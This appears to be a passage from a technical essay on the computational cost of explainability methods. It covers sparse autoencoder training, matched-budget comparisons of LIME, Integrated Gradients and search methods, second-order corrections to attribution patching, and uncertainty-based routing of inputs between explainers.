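Some one-off computation, such as training a sparse autoencoder, serves many people. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few active features from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers train it once and can then use its features to explain any number of outputs. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a public collection of autoencoders for seven language models, includes one with about 32,000 features for layers of 2,048 numbers in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Computing the features for one layer takes about 134 million FLOPs per token, about 4% of the model's forward pass.

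Training an autoencoder can take between about one and several hundred GPU-hours. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) trained 30 autoencoders for each of two models, using half a billion tokens of text and two A800 GPUs. This took 17 hours for the 2-billion-parameter model and 60 hours for the 9-billion-parameter model, or about one and four GPU-hours per autoencoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) took about 12 hours on an H100 to train an autoencoder on 1.5 billion tokens. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) used 80 gigabytes of text and needed 116 A100-hours for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 352 for one with 1.5 billion. Since the text was the same and the second model was no larger, most of that difference probably comes from how efficiently the GPUs ran.

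These figures are for one autoencoder, which normally covers one layer. Training a separate autoencoder for every layer multiplies the computation by the number of layers. *ScopeSAE* (2026) therefore trains a single one for nine candidate layers, which took 7.9 hours on an A800 for a small Llama model. Before training, the text also has to be run through the explained model to get its activations. *SPARC* (2025) reports that this took much longer than training the autoencoder on the stored results. If there is enough disk space to keep the activations, a second autoencoder can be trained without repeating this step.

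One very large project shows how far the cost can rise. *Gemma Scope* (2024) contains more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project stored about 20 pebibytes of activations and used over 20% of the computation that went into training GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. OpenAI put GPT-3's training at about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOPs, so Gemma Scope took more than $6 \times 10^{22}$. (A fifth of GPT-3's electricity would be about 257 megawatt-hours, going by the 1,287 in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), but later hardware probably needed less energy for the same operations.)

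No other explainer produces the same output as Gemma Scope, so there is no obvious method to compare it with in a break-even calculation, but its average training compute per explanation is still informative. Over a million explanations, the average is more than 60,000 TFLOPs, over 60 times as much as Shapley sampling takes for the film review. Over a billion explanations, it is just over 60 TFLOPs, less than one run of KernelSHAP on the review.

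Published totals also differ in what they include. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports 1,000 to 1,200 H200-hours but leaves out exploratory runs that did not lead to published numbers. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, training the autoencoders took about 84 H100-hours and evaluating them at various stages took 500 to 650. The paper estimates that the whole project used two to three times the itemised total. Someone repeating the final training run can ignore the exploratory runs, but finding good settings for a new model will probably require similar ones.

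## How should cost be compared when explanations differ in accuracy?

Integrated Gradients took 40 passes because the developer chose 20 steps. More steps would take more passes and probably bring the scores closer to their exact values. Most explainers have a similar setting, such as the number of permutations or masked copies, and anyone can make a method look efficient by lowering it. A cost figure therefore means little without the accuracy of the explanations it produced.

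Accuracy also improves at different rates. Halving the error of Shapley sampling takes four times as many passes, whereas Integrated Gradients halved its error in the one-input network with twice as many. Suppose explainer A has an error of $1/\sqrt{b}$ after $b$ passes, and explainer B has an error of $10/b$:

| Passes | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
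| 400 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

A matched-budget comparison gives explainers A and B the same budget and compares their accuracy. With 25 passes, A has half the error of B, but with 400 passes, A has twice the error. Fixing the accuracy and comparing the cost gives a result that depends just as much on the point chosen. To reach an error of 0.2, A needs 25 passes and B needs 50. To reach 0.025, A needs 1,600 and B needs 400. A plot of error against cost shows both comparisons and the crossing at 100 passes. It usually takes more runs, although a single long run of Shapley sampling gives the whole curve if the program saves its estimate after each permutation.

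The budget at which the two error curves cross depends on the unit of cost. If each of B's passes takes twice as many operations as one of A's, and $b$ counts operations in units of A's pass, B's error becomes $20/b$ and the curves cross at 400 instead of 100. For any budget between 100 and 400, B therefore has the lower error when the budget is counted in passes, but A does when it is counted in operations.

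Researchers who propose a method usually also choose the budget. You and colleagues allow 20 forward passes, the number their own method needs to run the model on its 20 groups of features. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* uses 5,000 for LIME, so the comparison at 20 passes gives little evidence of how LIME would perform at its usual settings.

### An allowance of 1,000 passes

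Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) ran a matched-budget comparison on BERT-base in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They used six text classification data sets, with 500 test texts from each, and trained ten copies of the model per data set.

Two scores measured accuracy. Sufficiency is the drop in the model's confidence when it is given only the tokens the explainer selected, so a low score is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when those tokens are hidden, so a high score is good. If the model's confidence in its answer is 90% with the full text, 88% with the selected tokens alone and 40% without them, sufficiency is 2 and comprehensiveness is 50. Hase and colleagues averaged each score over four selections, which ranged from 5% to 50% of the text.

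Each explainer had 1,000 forward and backward passes in total, including those for checking the explanation. LIME used 996 on masked copies and four on the check, one for each selection size. Integrated Gradients used 996 passes for its 498 steps and the same four for the check. The search methods try many sets of tokens and keep the best, so every pass is used for both the explanation and the check. Random search draws the sets at random. Parallel local search, which Hase and colleagues introduced, starts from ten random sets, makes small swaps and keeps those that improve the score.

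Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search, by up to 7.6 points on sufficiency and 17 on comprehensiveness. Integrated Gradients did worse than both LIME and random search in all 20 comparisons that included it. This evaluation favours the search methods, though, because they directly optimise the score used to compare them. Integrated Gradients is designed for a different purpose, and extra passes beyond a few hundred steps probably make little difference to its scores.

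The allowance also gave the searches more passes in total than LIME. LIME ranks all the tokens in one run and takes all four selections from that ranking, but a search has to start again for each size. In the main comparison, every search had 1,000 passes per size, so its average across the four sizes took 4,000 passes, while LIME's took 1,000. Hase and colleagues repeated the test with 250 passes per size, so that each search also used 1,000 in total. The searches then did better than LIME in 15 of 24 comparisons and worse in eight.

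The two budgets produce a real pair of crossing curves on FEVER, a data set in which the model checks a claim against a document. The figures are comprehensiveness scores for the ordinarily trained models:

| Method | 250 passes per size | 1,000 passes per size |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 29.1 | 32.5 |
| Parallel local search | 25.8 | 37.7 |
| LIME (1,000 passes in total) | 33.9 | 33.9 |

Parallel local search ranks last at the smaller budget and first at the larger one. The margins of error are about three points either way, so random search's lead at the smaller budget is uncertain on this data set alone. However, the two searches also switched order on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension data set.

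### The same allowance in operations and hours

Hase and colleagues count a backward pass as equal to a forward pass. On that count, with an allowance of 1,000 forward-equivalents, Integrated Gradients would have 996 left after the check, enough for 498 steps. If a backward pass counts as 1.1 forward-equivalents, the number of steps falls to 474. If the program also computes weight gradients, it falls to 332. The ranking would probably stay the same, since Integrated Gradients was far behind and the extra steps barely improved its results.

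Giving each method the same number of hours would change the comparison much more. Hase and colleagues timed the methods on 500 texts from their longest data set, with 1,000 passes per text and one selection size, on an RTX 2080 GPU. LIME took 2.5 hours, random search and parallel local search each took 5, and Integrated Gradients took 11. Anchors, an older search method, took 17, and was so slow that they had to test it on fewer copies of the model. Operation counts explain a factor of at most 1.5 between LIME and Integrated Gradients, but Integrated Gradients took 4.4 times as long.

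If each method ran for 2.5 hours, Integrated Gradients could take about 110 steps and parallel local search could make about 500 passes per size. On FEVER, parallel local search lost to LIME when it used 250 passes per size and won when it used 1,000, so these results don't show which method would win in equal time.

### The cost of checking

Four passes out of 1,000 hardly matter, but they would add a tenth to the developer's 40-pass explanation and are twice as many as a plain gradient needs.

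Other checks take far more computation. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* tests whether explanations are stable by adding noise to the input and explaining it again. One of its experiments does this 30 times per input, so the check takes 30 times as much computation as the explanation. That experiment used a fast explainer for decision trees. With LIME at 5,000 copies of the input per explanation, the same check would take 150,000 model evaluations.

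Whether to include the cost of a check depends on who runs it and how often. The cost per explanation should include the checks that a search needs in order to work, and the tests a developer runs on every explanation before showing it to a user. If a researcher checks 500 texts to find good settings, that is a one-off cost, like training an amortised explainer.

### A correction to attribution patching

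Zhang and Wang compared methods over a range of budgets. If $g$ is the gradient and $\delta$ the change in a head's activation, their second-order correction turns attribution patching's estimate $g \cdot \delta$ into

$$\hat\Delta = g \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. The multi-step version splits $\delta$ into equal parts and applies the formula to each.

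The tests covered language models from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to Gemma-2-9B on three tasks. In the names task, the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the second prompt swaps a name. In the years task, it has to finish a sentence about a war with a year later than the war's first year. In the third task, it completes factual statements. The error measure is the average absolute error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as measured by activation patching, divided by the range of true effects.

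In the nine comparisons below, the correction uses five steps and Integrated Gradients uses ten, so both have a cost of 10 in Zhang and Wang's unit.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Correction | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, names | 16.5% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
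| Pythia-410M, years | 35.7% | 21.5% | 24.6% |
| GPT-2, years | 44.1% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, facts | 41.6% | 32.1% | 32.0% |

Zhang and Wang count seven ties and two wins for the correction. The wins, on the names task with GPT-2 and Qwen, are both by less than half a percentage point. One of the ties, on the years task with GPT-2, is a gap of almost ten points that was not statistically significant. A tie here means that the test showed no significant difference between the methods, which is weaker than showing that they are equally good.

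The names task with Pythia-410M is the hardest case and the basis for the claimed 3.5-fold reduction in cost, since the correction had a lower error at a cost of 10 than Integrated Gradients had at a cost of 35. But the error of Integrated Gradients was 18.47% at a cost of 35 and only 17.26% at a cost of 10, so the comparison uses a setting with both a higher cost and a higher error than another in the same table. The correction's error does not fall steadily with cost either, because a single step, at a cost of 2, overshoots and raises the error from the 22.3% of plain attribution patching to 47.5%.

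### What one unit of that cost contains

Zhang and Wang measure cost in backward passes per head per prompt. For Integrated Gradients this is literal, because they apply it to each head separately. For the correction, they explain that two backward passes per step serve all the heads together. Equal costs in their unit can therefore be very unequal amounts of work. Pythia-410M has 384 heads, and one prompt takes the following numbers of passes, forward passes included:

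| Method | Passes for all 384 heads |
|---|---|
| Correction, five steps, all heads together | 15 |
| Activation patching (exact) | 384 |
| Correction, five steps, each head separately | 5,760 |
| Integrated Gradients, ten steps | 7,680 |

(The table leaves out the unpatched runs, which add one or two passes.)

Activation patching gives the exact effect of a head in one forward pass. Integrated Gradients spends 20 passes per head on approximating the same number, so beating it is not much of an achievement. The correction is worth using only if it handles the heads together, and then it computes something slightly different. For head $i$, the shared calculation gives

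$$\delta_i^\top \sum_j H_{ij}\, \delta_j$$

which includes the head's interactions with all the others, while its separate effect needs only the part with $j = i$. Zhang and Wang raise the same objection to a cheap version of Integrated Gradients that changes all heads at once. It matters which version produced the accuracies. Their timing of 2.2 seconds per prompt for all components of Pythia-410M fits the shared version better.

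The agreement between the nominal threefold compute of a one-step correction and the measured 2.8 is also less reassuring than it seems, because the threefold figure leaves out the forward passes of attribution patching. If we count both unpatched runs, the correction takes four passes and attribution patching takes three, a ratio of 1.3. The measured ratio is much higher, probably because the second backward pass differentiates the first and so takes far more computation than an ordinary pass.

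The ratio also varies. When Zhang and Wang scored the connections between components instead of the components themselves, the one-step correction took 3.6 times as long as attribution patching on GPT-2, but about the same time on a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. On GPT-2, five steps ran faster than one, so fixed overheads may have affected those timings.

### Spending more on some components

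An average cost per head assumes that every head gets the same treatment. Zhang and Wang propose correcting only the heads whose first-order estimates look unreliable, which they judge by the relative size of the second-order term:

$$R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|g \cdot \delta|}$$

If the estimate is 0.10 and the second-order term would change it by 0.05, $R$ is 0.5. On the names task with GPT-2, correcting only the heads with $R$ of at least 0.1 kept 97% of the improvement at a reported 28% of the cost. With a threshold of 0.3, the method flagged 7% to 19% of components in three models and reduced the median error by 10% to 30%.

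$R$ contains $\delta^\top H \delta$, the term that the correction adds. A program that has calculated $R$ for every head has already done the most computationally demanding part of a one-step correction for every head, so the 28% must leave out the computation used for flagging. Flagging can still save later steps. If the program treats heads separately, uses two backward passes on each to get $R$, and then gives five steps to the 19% it flags, it averages 3.9 backward passes per head, compared with 10 if every head gets five steps.

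Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, avoid this problem by using activation patching on a small sample of components. They use the median error in the sample to correct the estimates for the rest, then use the remaining budget to measure the components with the largest estimates exactly. Over many prompts, the method also identifies components with recurring errors. With 144 heads, 20 exact measurements would raise the total from attribution patching's three passes to 23, compared with 146 for patching every head. The total includes both forward and backward passes, but these can be converted to forward-equivalents because they all go through the same model.

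### Spending more on some inputs

*Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* applies the idea to whole inputs. It sends inputs with low model uncertainty to an explainer that needs little compute, and those with high uncertainty to one that needs much more. This uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. For a neural network, the paper estimates it by running the model 50 times with random units switched off and measuring how much the outputs vary.

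Let $m$ be the cost of estimating the uncertainty, $c$ and $e$ the costs of the cheap and expensive explainers, and $\nu$ the share of inputs that go to the expensive one. The average cost per input is

$$m + (1 - \nu)\,c + \nu e$$

and this is lower than using the expensive explainer for everything only if $m < (1 - \nu)(e - c)$. Suppose a tenth of the film reviews go to Shapley sampling and the rest to Integrated Gradients. The average is 50 + 36 + 1,024 = 1,110 passes, about a ninth of the 10,240 for Shapley sampling alone. If the second explainer hides 50 phrases for 51 passes instead, the average is 91, and the developer would save computation by dropping the gate and hiding phrases in every review.

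The three costs cannot always be measured in passes. For gradient-boosted trees, the paper estimates uncertainty with a separate random forest, and evaluating the forest once takes a different amount of work than evaluating the explained model once. TreeSHAP makes no model passes. To combine these costs, the developer would have to add up operations, seconds or joules.

The paper proposes this routing but does not test its cost. It instead tests the cost of a simpler scheme that leaves the most uncertain inputs unexplained. The cost relative to explaining every input is $m/d + (1 - \nu)$, where $m$ is the number of evaluations used to estimate the uncertainty, $d$ is the number used for an explanation, and $\nu$ is the share of inputs left unexplained. With 50 evaluations for the uncertainty, 5,000 for LIME and half the inputs left unexplained, the relative cost is 0.51. The paper measures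 accuracy as the rank correlation between the feature scores for an input and for noisy copies of it, where 1 means that the order of the features never changes.

| Data set | TreeSHAP, all inputs | TreeSHAP, half | LIME, all inputs | LIME, half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.740 | 0.777 | 0.747 | 0.725 |
| Dry beans | 0.821 | 0.937 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| Rice | 0.879 | 0.965 | 0.751 | 0.811 |

Stability rose in five of the six cases at about half the cost. However, an explainer that returned the same ranking for every input would have a perfect stability score of 1, so stability is weak evidence of accuracy. The paper also reports that removing the top features changed the output more for low-uncertainty inputs, which suggests that their explanations are more faithful as well. Part of that effect may come from the model, since a confident prediction can fall further.

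These results don't show that routing would work. TreeSHAP's Shapley values are exact, so its unstable explanations for uncertain inputs can't be due to too little computation. The instability must come largely from the model, and an explainer that uses more computation may not remove it. To find out, someone would have to run two explainers on the same uncertain inputs, one that uses little computation and one that uses a lot.

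### Accuracy without an agreed measure

A matched budget makes the costs equal but doesn't settle which measure of accuracy to compare. In the test by Hase et al., LIME did worse than random search in nine of ten comparisons on sufficiency but better in seven of ten on comprehensiveness. You et al. found a similar split between the insertion test, which adds an image's highest-scoring parts first, and the deletion test, which removes them first. Their version of LIME did better than Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, on insertion but worse on deletion.

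The scores also depend on how the model handles hidden text. Hase and colleagues trained a second set of models partly on texts with randomly hidden tokens. The models' accuracy on ordinary texts hardly changed, but the comprehensiveness score of random search fell by up to 24 points.

Hase and colleagues discuss a further objection, from Nicola De Cao and others, about a model that decides whether a sequence has more 8s than 1s. A search for tokens that preserve the answer may return a single 8, even though the model counted every digit. Hase and colleagues reply that the objective is at fault, not the search. Their reply defends searching, but it also implies that a search that needs little compute is of little use if its objective is wrong.

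People can agree on a narrower kind of accuracy, which is how close an explainer comes to its own exact result. For Shapley sampling, that result is the exact Shapley value; for attribution patching, it is the effect that activation patching measures; and for a search, it is the best set of tokens. Hase and colleagues found the best sets for 500 very short film reviews by trying every possibility. Parallel local search came within 0.01 points of the optimum on both scores, so a larger search budget could have improved those results very little.

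Checking convergence often takes little extra computation. The completeness test for Integrated Gradients takes one extra pass, though it can miss errors that cancel out, such as one token's score being 0.1 too high and another's 0.1 too low. Comparing each token's score at 20 and 40 steps would catch them. For Shapley sampling, the likely error in a token's score can be estimated from how much the token's effect on the output varies between permutations. If that effect has a standard deviation of 0.05, 20 permutations give a standard error of 0.011. Reducing the standard error to 0.005 takes 100 permutations, or 51,200 passes for the review.

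A convergence curve can also reveal a problem that you would miss by measuring error at a single budget. Zhang and Wang argue that their version of Integrated Gradients recovers a head's exact patching effect, so its error should approach zero as the number of steps increases. On the hardest case, though, the error was higher with 35 steps than with ten. Too few steps can't explain that increase. The cause might be a mismatch between the path and the patch, or numerical error.

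Integrated Gradients and Shapley sampling can have different exact scores, so they are not interchangeable even when both have converged. The developer can find out how many passes, operations or joules each method needs to come within 0.005 of its own exact scores. Choosing between the two sets of scores requires a separate judgement about what the explanation is for.
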